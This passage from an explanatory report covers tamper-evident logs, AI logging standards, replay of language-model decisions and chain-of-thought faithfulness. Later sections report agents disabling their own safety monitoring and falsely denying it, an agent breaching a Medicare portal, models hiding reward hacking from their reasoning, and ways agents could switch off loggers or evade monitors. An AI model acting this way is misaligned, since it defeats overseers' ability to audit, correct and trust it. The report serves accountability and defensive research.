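For the second entry, 37 × 641 + 583 is 24,300, which gives a hash of 4300. With the false score the sum is 24,260, so the stored hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. An auditor who recomputes the chain can find the first entry that doesn't match.

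The toy rule is easy to cheat. Setting the third score to 2182 would bring the chain back to 9802 and hide the change from then on. Modern functions such as SHA-256 prevent this, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash.

A chain reveals an edit if whoever made it cannot also change the hashes. The bank can change both. It only has to replace 4300, 9802 and 3292 with 4260, 8322 and 8532, and the false log verifies. It can also delete the fourth entry, because a chain still verifies when entries are missing from its end, as it did after Shaw's crashes. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but not at the last entry, because no later entry referred to it.

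Both tricks fail if an outsider wrote down 3292 on the day of the fourth decision, because the rewritten chain ends in 8532 and the shortened one in 9802.

### Keys that change with every entry

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes how to detect tampering with entries written before an intruder took over the computer that keeps the log. The computer uses a secret key to calculate an authentication code for each entry, then replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001. Because the hash can't be reversed, the intruder can't recover the earlier keys and forge codes for the first 1,000 entries. A trusted computer elsewhere holds the starting key, so it can derive all the later keys and check the log.

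The intruder can still delete entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out in an earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, that no cryptographic method can prevent this. But the intruder can't replace the deleted entries with valid ones, so the trusted computer will notice the gap at the next contact. After the takeover, the intruder can also write anything in new entries.

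This method protects a bank from hackers better than it protects an applicant from the bank. If the bank also runs the trusted computer, it has the starting key and can forge every code. Even if someone else holds the starting key, the bank could secretly copy the keys that its machine is supposed to erase. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email in which Kelsey himself warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

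Schneier and Kelsey also suggested that several machines record one another's latest hashes. If the machines belonged to different companies, a bank that wanted to rewrite last month's log would need the other companies to rewrite theirs.

### Timestamps and outside copies

A trusted timestamp stops the bank from backdating a rewritten log. Under the standard *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the bank sends its latest hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it. The authority sees only the hash, so the bank discloses no customer data. If the bank rewrites the log in June, an honest authority will not certify the new hash as dating from 11 May.

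A timestamp proves that a version of the log existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only version. A bank could keep two logs from the start, have both stamped, and later produce whichever suits it. It could also throw away an inconvenient stamp. Getting stamps on a fixed schedule makes that harder, because a bank that normally gets one every hour would have to explain a missing one.

In the European Union, a timestamp provider is "qualified" if it meets set requirements and is under official supervision. Courts presume that a qualified provider's timestamp gives the correct time and that nobody has altered the data since, unless someone proves otherwise. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling and recording AI agents' actions, would have such a provider stamp a summary of the log at intervals so that the presumption applies. This presumption is much narrower than the English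 one that helped to convict the subpostmasters, because it does not imply that the entries were correct when they were stamped.

Outsiders can also hold the hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), another proposal for agent records, traces linked hashes to research on timestamping by Haber and Stornetta. In 1995 Surety, a company based on that research, began printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week, so anyone backdating a document would have had to change the newspaper in every library.

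The bank can change or delete new log entries without a trace until the next outside copy is made. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that, at one event per second, publishing a hash after every 100 events leaves the bank a window of 100 seconds, and publishing one after every 1,000 events leaves about 17 minutes. A nightly copy would give the bank the whole working day to alter or delete the record of a bad decision.

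### Merkle trees, public logs and witnesses

An applicant who wants to check an old entry in a hash chain against the latest hash has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The system hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one hash remains, called the root.

In a tree of four entries, an applicant who has the second entry needs only two hashes from the bank, the hash of the first entry and the combined hash of the third and fourth. The applicant can then compute the root and compare it with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of 1,048,576 entries requires 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The hashes reveal practically nothing about the other applicants, provided the bank adds random data to each entry before hashing it.

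*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two methods for a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was in the log might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, but took 3 KB with Crosby and Wallach's tree. They assumed that the log's owner might be dishonest, so they added a second kind of proof, which shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. A bank that had deleted the refusal overnight could not produce that proof.

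The log's owner could still show one version to applicants and another to the regulator, each consistent with its own earlier entries. To catch this, people have to compare the roots they received. In Crosby and Wallach's design, users of the log pass each signed root to auditors immediately, or the owner publishes it. The design also needs at least one honest auditor, and Crosby and Wallach stress that nobody will detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created such conflicting versions, they could detect them only by comparing the roots with published ones.

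The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Anyone can search these logs, which can only be added to. In September 2015 Google found an entry showing that Symantec, a major issuer, had created a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec then reported 23 such test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. A second audit by Symantec found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

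Google could act on this because it also makes the Chrome browser. It required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, and Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has required every newly issued public certificate to be in the logs.

A bank can't publish its loan decisions like this, but it could publish the roots and let applicants check their own entries. Few applicants would check before a dispute. An independent witness can do part of the checking for them. The witness is a program, run by another organisation, that countersigns each new root after confirming that it extends the previous one. It doesn't need to read any entries.

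### Write-once storage

Hashes reveal a deletion but can't restore the entry. Write-once storage is meant to prevent deletion. The US rule for brokers dates from the era of optical disks, and Federal Register (1997) describes its requirement for "non-rewriteable, non-erasable technology". Printing the log on paper also works, and Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Many newer write-once products use ordinary hard disks and block overwriting only in software, which an insider with full access may be able to get around.

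According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), brokers may now instead keep records in their ordinary business systems if those systems also keep an audit trail from which the original can be recreated. Rule 17a-4 (eCFR) requires the trail to show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. If the rule covered the loan log, the trail would show that someone had changed 583 to 543.

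The audit-trail alternative is more convenient for firms but requires more trust in them. The rule doesn't require a hash chain or an outside copy of the hashes, so a firm that controlled the audit-trail software might be able to falsify the trail along with the records. The rule does require a backup or similar redundancy, and a senior executive or an outside party must promise to give regulators the records if the firm fails to. The SEC may change the rules again, since its 2026 agenda includes possible changes to brokers' recordkeeping, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

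Regulators have enforced the write-once requirement without showing that anyone altered a record. In 2016 the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a form that allowed changes. The fines ranged from $500,000 to $4 million, and some firms' failures affected hundreds of millions of records, according to the law firm Hunton.

Permanent records can conflict with privacy law's limits on retention. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises AI agents' actions, addresses this by erasing the encrypted content of old entries but keeping their hashes, so the chain can still be verified. Bindschaedler and colleagues would destroy the decryption keys instead, but say that whether this satisfies the GDPR depends on the circumstances. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, the log's owner can prove that they deleted only entries that had reached an agreed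 age. After any of these deletions, an applicant who kept a copy of an entry can use the hash to show that it matches the original, but nobody can recover a lost entry from its hash.

### Forensic copies and the chain of custody

Once a dispute begins, an investigator can preserve the entire contents of a disk by making a forensic image. The investigator connects the disk through a device that blocks any writing to it, copies every bit, including the remains of deleted files, and hashes both the disk and the copy to confirm that they match. Such an image let the plaintiffs' expert recover the crash data that a Tesla had deleted.

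The chain of custody is a record of everyone who held the disk or the copy, when they had it and what they did with it. If police left a disk in an unlocked office for a week, the defence could argue that someone changed it. Comparing the disk's current hash with one taken before that week would show whether the data had changed.

Imaging a disk and hashing the image does not protect against earlier changes to the log, because an image of a doctored log matches the doctored log. Cloud software often has no single disk to copy, so the investigator may receive only an export that the log's owner prepared. A matching hash then shows only that the export has not changed since it was hashed.

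### The tachograph

The digital tachograph has been compulsory in most new heavy lorries and coaches in the EU since May 2006. It records speed, distance and the driver's hours, so officials can check, for example, whether the driver took a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel. A sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted signals to a unit in the cab. The unit stores the record, copies the driver's activities to a personal smart card, and signs the data when someone downloads them.

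Editing a downloaded file invalidates its signature. Destroying the unit's copy leaves the copy on the card intact. Employers must download the card at least every 28 days and the unit at least every 90 days, which creates further copies.

Officials use few signed machine records as regularly as those from tachographs. EU countries must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work, and at least 30% of the checked days must be checked at the roadside. An officer who stops a lorry can insert a control card, download the signed record and fine the driver based on it.

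Cheating therefore often involves tampering with the sensor. A magnet placed against it can stop it from registering movement, so the unit records and signs a rest period while the lorry is doing 80 km/h. A driver can also use a colleague's card, which records the driver's hours under the colleague's name with a valid signature. In both cases the signature correctly identifies the equipment that produced the record. Counts of detected manipulation can't show how common these tricks are, because a successful one leaves a record that looks normal.

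In response, the EU has required new tachographs since October 2012 to compare the gearbox signal with an independent source of motion data. Models required since June 2019 also use satellite positioning. If the sources don't match, the unit records a conflict. The newer models can send such warnings by short-range radio to roadside officers, who use them to decide which lorries to stop. The warning can't lead to an automatic fine. An officer still has to find the magnet, or show from evidence such as a fuel receipt or toll record that the lorry was moving.

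### Verifiable records of AI agents

The software that runs an AI agent, called the harness, can also sign a false record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness leave out a reply from the AI model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the harness's hash-chain check because the harness had falsified the entries before hashing them.

A study of 16 agent frameworks found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. A harness can leave things out of the record without any dishonesty. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool request at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of its records lacked requests that the model had made.

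Dai and colleagues then kept a second record, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In a separate set, human readers who had only the harness's record flagged only 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

The researchers ran the harness and also kept the second record. A company that did both could falsify both, so someone else needs to keep the second record. The supplier of the AI model is an obvious candidate because it receives every request, and in these tests its stored copies matched the second record exactly. But a supplier that agrees to zero data retention has no copies to compare. Even when a supplier does keep copies, they wouldn't show whether an email that the agent wrote reached anyone.

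Other proposals concentrate on sealing the record, and their running costs are low:

| Proposal | Time to record an action | Other measurements | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 0.048 milliseconds, against 0.020 for a plain log | 512 bytes per event, against 272; about $2.30 to publish roots for 100,000 events | Actions that bypass the recorder |
| Zhang (2026), in *Right to History* | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds | About 400 actions a second; a 448-byte proof for a log of 10,000 entries | Changes by an owner with full control of the computer |

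The 0.048 milliseconds that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe as added time is the total time, and the addition is less than 0.03 milliseconds. Their tests used mostly artificial workloads. The $2.30 is the cost on a cheap secondary blockchain, and publishing the same roots on Ethereum's main network would cost $6,885 at the prices they assumed. Even so, a delay of a millisecond would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply.

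The harder problem is an agent that can change its own logging. Zhang's system does not protect against someone with administrator rights, who could stop the program and rebuild the whole tree. An agent with the same rights could switch off the logger, act and switch it on again, and the next entry would still link correctly to the last one. If the logger also sent an outsider a signal every minute, the outsider could see the gap but not what the agent did during it. It is safer to run the logger on a separate machine that the agent can't control and to route the agent's actions through that machine. Both papers suggest protected hardware that could prove to outsiders which logging software is running, but neither implements it.

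A draft internet standard for AI agents would require tamper-evident audit records, according to Zhao and colleagues, but the draft is not binding. No court or regulator appears to have relied on a record from any of these proposed systems.

Courts have accepted the underlying techniques in simpler disputes. In a 2018 copyright case, the claimant had saved the offending web page and put a hash of the evidence on public blockchains, and China's Hangzhou Internet Court accepted this as proof of the infringement. Under rules that China's Supreme People's Court issued in 2021, judges may presume that nobody has altered such data since its hash went on a blockchain. If a party disputes whether the data was genuine before then, the judge must examine that separately.

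## What must a log contain for an outsider to reconstruct a decision by an AI system?

To reconstruct one decision, an outsider needs its inputs and output, the version of every component involved, identifiers that tie these together, and documentation that explains how to read them. For a language model or an AI agent, the log must also contain everything the model read. Even then, a rerun may give a different answer. The draft standards for the EU AI Act let the provider choose most of the fields.

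### What usable formats have in common

Outsiders have had most success with formats that somebody designed for them to read. These formats tend to share five features:

| Feature | Example | What can go wrong in an AI log without it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of fields, with units and sampling rates | Flight recorders | "Income 2,450" could be monthly or yearly, before or after tax |
| A common clock | EU trading records | Nobody can tell whether an approval came before or after the action |
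| Identifiers that link events | The US Consolidated Audit Trail | Nobody can match an agent's search to the customer it concerned |
| A version for every component | Recorders for automated driving | Nobody knows which edition of a policy the system applied |
| A decoding method that outsiders can get | Car crash recorders | Only the vendor can read the file |

Logs that don't link actions to cases or record document versions have caused trouble in practice. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that checked the identity of new customers for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found that the company had logged the agents' tool calls (their requests to other programs) but could not trace them to individual cases. The audit also found an outdated policy among the documents the agents searched. Because of this policy, the agents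 kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Every log entry could have looked normal, because the agents were correctly applying the policy they found.

Guda and colleagues propose attaching a case identifier to every event and recording the messages that agents send one another. One agent may fetch documents, another interpret them and a third decide, so a log of each model's answers would not show how a document affected the outcome. US lenders need that information because Regulation B requires the reasons they give for refusing credit to describe the factors they "actually considered". Guda and colleagues also prove that an auditor can check their five controls using only the case identifier, but the proof does not cover actions that nobody recorded.

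### What the draft standards require

Two unfinished standards cover AI logs. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in general, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that connects logging to Article 12 of the EU AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international committee settles the technical content and the European committee maps it to the law. That mapping lets a provider who follows the European standard be presumed compliant.

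The international draft of November 2025, reproduced in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), concedes that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". It therefore tells them to choose events according to risk. Possible triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and the outcomes, signs of bias, and human intervention. A summary by the German technology association VDE (2025) describes the information that each log must contain. Here is how the draft compares with the older formats:

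| Feature | Draft ISO/IEC 24970 |
|---|---|
| Fields, units and rates | No fixed schema, though an annex offers a sample structure. Providers log inputs and outputs as often as is feasible and the risk requires. |
| Common clock | Entries "should" have timestamps, with accuracy suited to the event. |
| Linking identifiers | Required if they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. |
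| Component versions | Logs must identify the components. |
| Decoding | The technical documentation must specify the log's data structures. |

An identifier may not show which version of a policy the system used. If the outdated policy and its replacement had both been called "customer checks", an outsider could not have found the mistake from a log that recorded only that name.

Much of the information VDE lists concerns errors, such as their codes, severity and how the system recovered. Engineers need this, but it is of little use to someone harmed by a system that worked as designed, because an unfair refusal produces no error code. The documentation duties may help outsiders more. Providers must justify the accuracy of their timestamps and explain what the system does when the log's memory is full, so an investigator can find out whether new entries overwrite old ones.

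The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention the people affected by the decisions. A log could show that version 4.2.1 was running normally in May without showing why the system refused a particular loan.

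The European draft could help those people in two ways. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a missing human confirmation could count as an event. Also, if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the log until the harm can be identified and attributed. That could be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum, although an employer might argue that losing one job opportunity is not irreversible.

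The draft also defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, which requires far more than an unaltered log, so a provider cannot support a claim of integrity with a hash chain alone.

Both standards are late. The international one reached its final draft in spring 2026, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page lists a planned German edition. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed both standards as under development in July 2026. The target publication dates are 30 May 2027 for the European standard and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the international one, about six months before the first logging duties begin on 2 December 2027.

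A published standard gives a presumption of compliance only after its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first standard written for the Act, which covers quality management. The Commission announced the standard's Official Journal reference on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A similar delay would leave providers three or four months to adapt their logs to the new standard.

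The rush may also affect the logging standard's content. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets an AI standard skip its final vote if the consultation goes well. The committee then leaves the comments it received for the next edition. If the logging standard skips the vote, a complaint that its fields are too vague would not change the first edition.

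### When a record can settle a question

Janssen's criterion is a way to test a list of log fields before any dispute arises. A record answers a yes-or-no question about particular events if some procedure, applied to the record alone, always gives the correct answer. No such procedure exists if two situations would produce the same record but the answer is yes in one and no in the other.

Janssen applies this to questions about whether an event in a certain legal category stood in a certain relation to another event. The record must then show both the category and the relation. In his main example, two AI agents work in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read a "deal room" of confidential documents, and agent B is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. An information barrier is supposed to stop the confidential information from reaching the traders.

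Suppose the log shows that A read document D-7 at 09:14 and that B sent message M-3 at 09:31, and that both actions were permitted. Perhaps A summarised a planned takeover in a shared memory and B passed the summary on. Or perhaps B wrote its message from public news. The log is the same either way, so it cannot settle whether the barrier held. More information changes what an outsider can establish:

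| Added to the log | What an outsider can then establish |
|---|---|
| Only the categories: D-7 is confidential, and M-3 went to traders | A read confidential information and B wrote to traders, but perhaps about something else |
| Only the relation: M-3 derives from D-7 | Information passed from one to the other, but it may have been harmless |
| Both | Confidential information reached the traders |

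The categories can be recorded outside the log, because Janssen accepts any "functionally equivalent form". For example, an outsider could use the document number to look up the document in a dated register of confidential documents. This may be better than relying on labels that an agent assigns as it works, since those can be wrong. The register needs dates because the takeover plan stops being confidential once the company announces it.

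Recording the relation is harder when a language model writes the message. If B's prompt contained both A's summary and a news article, a log can show that the model received both, but not which one it used. A firm could treat everything in the prompt as a source, which is practical but raises false alarms. Under a stricter definition, the barrier would hold only if B's messages would have been the same whatever A had read. The log of a single run cannot show that, because the definition compares different runs. Janssen also acknowledges that the connection can be missing from the record entirely, for instance when a person copies text from one screen to another.

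To establish that a person could have stopped an action, the log must also show who had the authority to do so and how much time they had. To establish that an agent had permission to act, it must show that somebody had granted the permission, that it covered this action, and that nobody had revoked it before the agent acted.

Janssen's planned experiment, which had no results as of July 2026, would give three expert panels the same cases. One panel would see a plain action log, another would also see how information flowed, and the third would get the legal categories as well. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be wrong or trivial for such cases. The most useful result for courts might be how often experts confidently answer a question when their log lacks the information needed to answer it.

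### The people around the system

Logs of inputs, outputs and errors can also miss what passed between the system and the people using it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that such logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. It proposes that they also record:

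- when authority passes between the person and the system;
- the role the system was meant to have and the role it actually played;
- the points at which a person checked its work;
- attempts to correct a misunderstanding;
- what the system's statements were based on;
- who owned the final decision.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. A Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt's screenshot of the conversation was enough to prove what the chatbot had told him. He could win without knowing where the wrong answer came from, which a fuller record might have shown.

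The paper's reading of Article 12 is debatable, because the Act expressly requires a log to identify the human reviewer only for remote biometric identification. The draft international standard narrows this gap somewhat by covering users' overrides and other human interventions. Some of the proposed fields also require judgment. Software can record that a recruiter accepted all 200 of its rankings, but a person has to decide whether the software was in effect choosing the candidates.

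### Replaying a language model's decision

An investigator may want to rerun a decision to see whether a different input would have changed it. With an old-fashioned scorecard, the logged inputs and the right version of the formula are enough. A language model needs much more:

| What the replay needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the operator's hidden instructions | A sentence the user never saw may have caused the refusal |
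| The retrieved documents, as they read at the time | The operator may have edited or replaced them since |
| The results of every tool call | An account balance or a web page may have changed |
| The exact model version | The supplier may have updated the model under the same name |
| The settings, such as the temperature | They control how much randomness there is in the answer |
| The version of the software that runs the agent | It decides what the model sees and which actions it can take |

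Usually no single party holds all of this, because the supplier keeps the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an unannounced update by the supplier can make a replay impossible, and that investigators have no established way to prove which version produced an answer. The complete text assembled for the model often exists only in memory while the model is answering, so the company has to save it then.

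Even with everything in the table, the answer can differ. A language model builds its answer from small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a score z and usually picks one at random, with probability

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose the only two options are "approve", with a score of 2.0, and "refuse", with a score of 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses in about 38% of runs. At 0.5 it refuses in about 27%, and as the temperature approaches zero it always approves.

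Setting the temperature to zero removes this source of randomness but not the effect of rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks.

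In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to one model 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When the lab changed the software so that the number of requests processed at once no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. Exact replay is therefore possible if the supplier accepts the slower speed, but a customer usually cannot arrange it alone.

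A replay can give a different answer even when the log is accurate, so an investigator should run the case many times and compare rates. Suppose a model refuses a 58-year-old's application in 150 of 200 runs, but in only 90 of 200 when the investigator changes only the applicant's age, to 35. The difference is far too large to be chance, so age affects this model's decisions, but that doesn't prove this applicant would have been approved at 35.

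Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on the ones before. If each of 20 steps had a 95% chance of coming out the same, the whole run would match only about 36% of the time. The investigator also can't let the agent send its emails or payments again, so has to feed it the recorded results. Once the rerun departs from the original, the agent may make a request that wasn't in the original run, and the log will have no result for it.

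A successful replay shows how a system reached its result but not whether the result was reasonable. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 that passes because the threshold for review is 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. The log may be enough to reproduce the score, but to judge whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that type of payment, an investigator needs to know why the company chose it.

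Solozobov also rates how well different systems can fill in a six-part decision record. Simple rule-based software can routinely fill in five parts and AI agents none, because an agent's decision, evidence and responsibility are spread across several components. These ratings come from analysis rather than an experiment. The rating for agents seems too pessimistic for a company that controls all the components and links their records, but it may be realistic when an agent relies on several other companies' services.

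### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent's log can run to hundreds of entries, so researchers have tested whether AI models can find the mistake that caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents in a dataset called Who and When. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

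The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. Models were better at identifying the agent when shown the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they went through the log step by step.

Later methods improved on this by predicting or testing what would have happened if a step had gone differently. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had a model infer the hidden cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict the result. This method found the right step in 47% of the logs from automatically built systems and 29% of those from hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) instead replayed failed runs with corrected steps to create examples for training a small model to do the task. Models have improved greatly since these tests, so the best tools can probably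 now do better than these figures.

Even a perfect score would not establish who is legally responsible. Suppose one agent misreads an invoice at step 4, and a second agent assigned to check the amount approves it at step 9. Correcting either step would have prevented the wrong payment. The researchers' definition selects step 4 because it came first, but a court might care more about why the company relied on such a weak check. The definition also depends on a prediction about a run that never took place. Such a tool is therefore more useful for helping an investigator decide where to look than as evidence in itself.

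### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can include that text. Experiments show that the text can leave out what drove the answer, even though it looks like a record of why the model decided as it did.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern.

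Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their answers. They did so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

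These percentages may not apply to current models or to longer tasks. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may have to write out the steps of a complicated plan to carry it out. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found support for this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. However, newer models may be getting better at evading monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model was better at this in some tests.

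The written reasoning is therefore much better evidence when it contains something incriminating than when it does not. If a hiring model wrote that a candidate was "close to retirement", a court would have good reason to suspect age discrimination. If the reasoning mentioned only qualifications, age might still have influenced the model. A lender can't safely copy the model's reasoning into a refusal letter, because the letter must give the real reasons. Running the model repeatedly with one input changed is a better test of what influenced it.

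The log may contain only a summary of the model's reasoning. Some suppliers give their customers nothing more, and another model may have written the summary. A well-kept log would include a label showing whether the text is the model's full reasoning or a summary.

### OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents misbehaved repeatedly in 2026, and the public accounts come largely from the company itself. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

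In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI's log of the agent's actions could show what the agent was asked to do and how it got in. To check that the effects were minor, an outsider would need to compare that log with the portal's own record of the data it released. The government didn't hear about the breach for at least two months, by which time a portal that kept its access log for only 30 days would have deleted the entries needed for this comparison.

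In October OpenAI described two other cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI could establish what the agents did and that the denial was false, but not why they did it, even though it had both the logs and the model itself. Any outside investigator is likely to have less access.

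The published cases also cannot show how often agents misbehaved. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. Two researchers, from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It may have kept logs of those runs, but nobody routinely checked them for misbehaviour. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run of its most capable models.

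The European Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission can't yet rely on Article 12 of the Act for the records, because the logging duties have not taken effect. Even when they do, they would cover a general-purpose agent only if it counted as a high-risk system.
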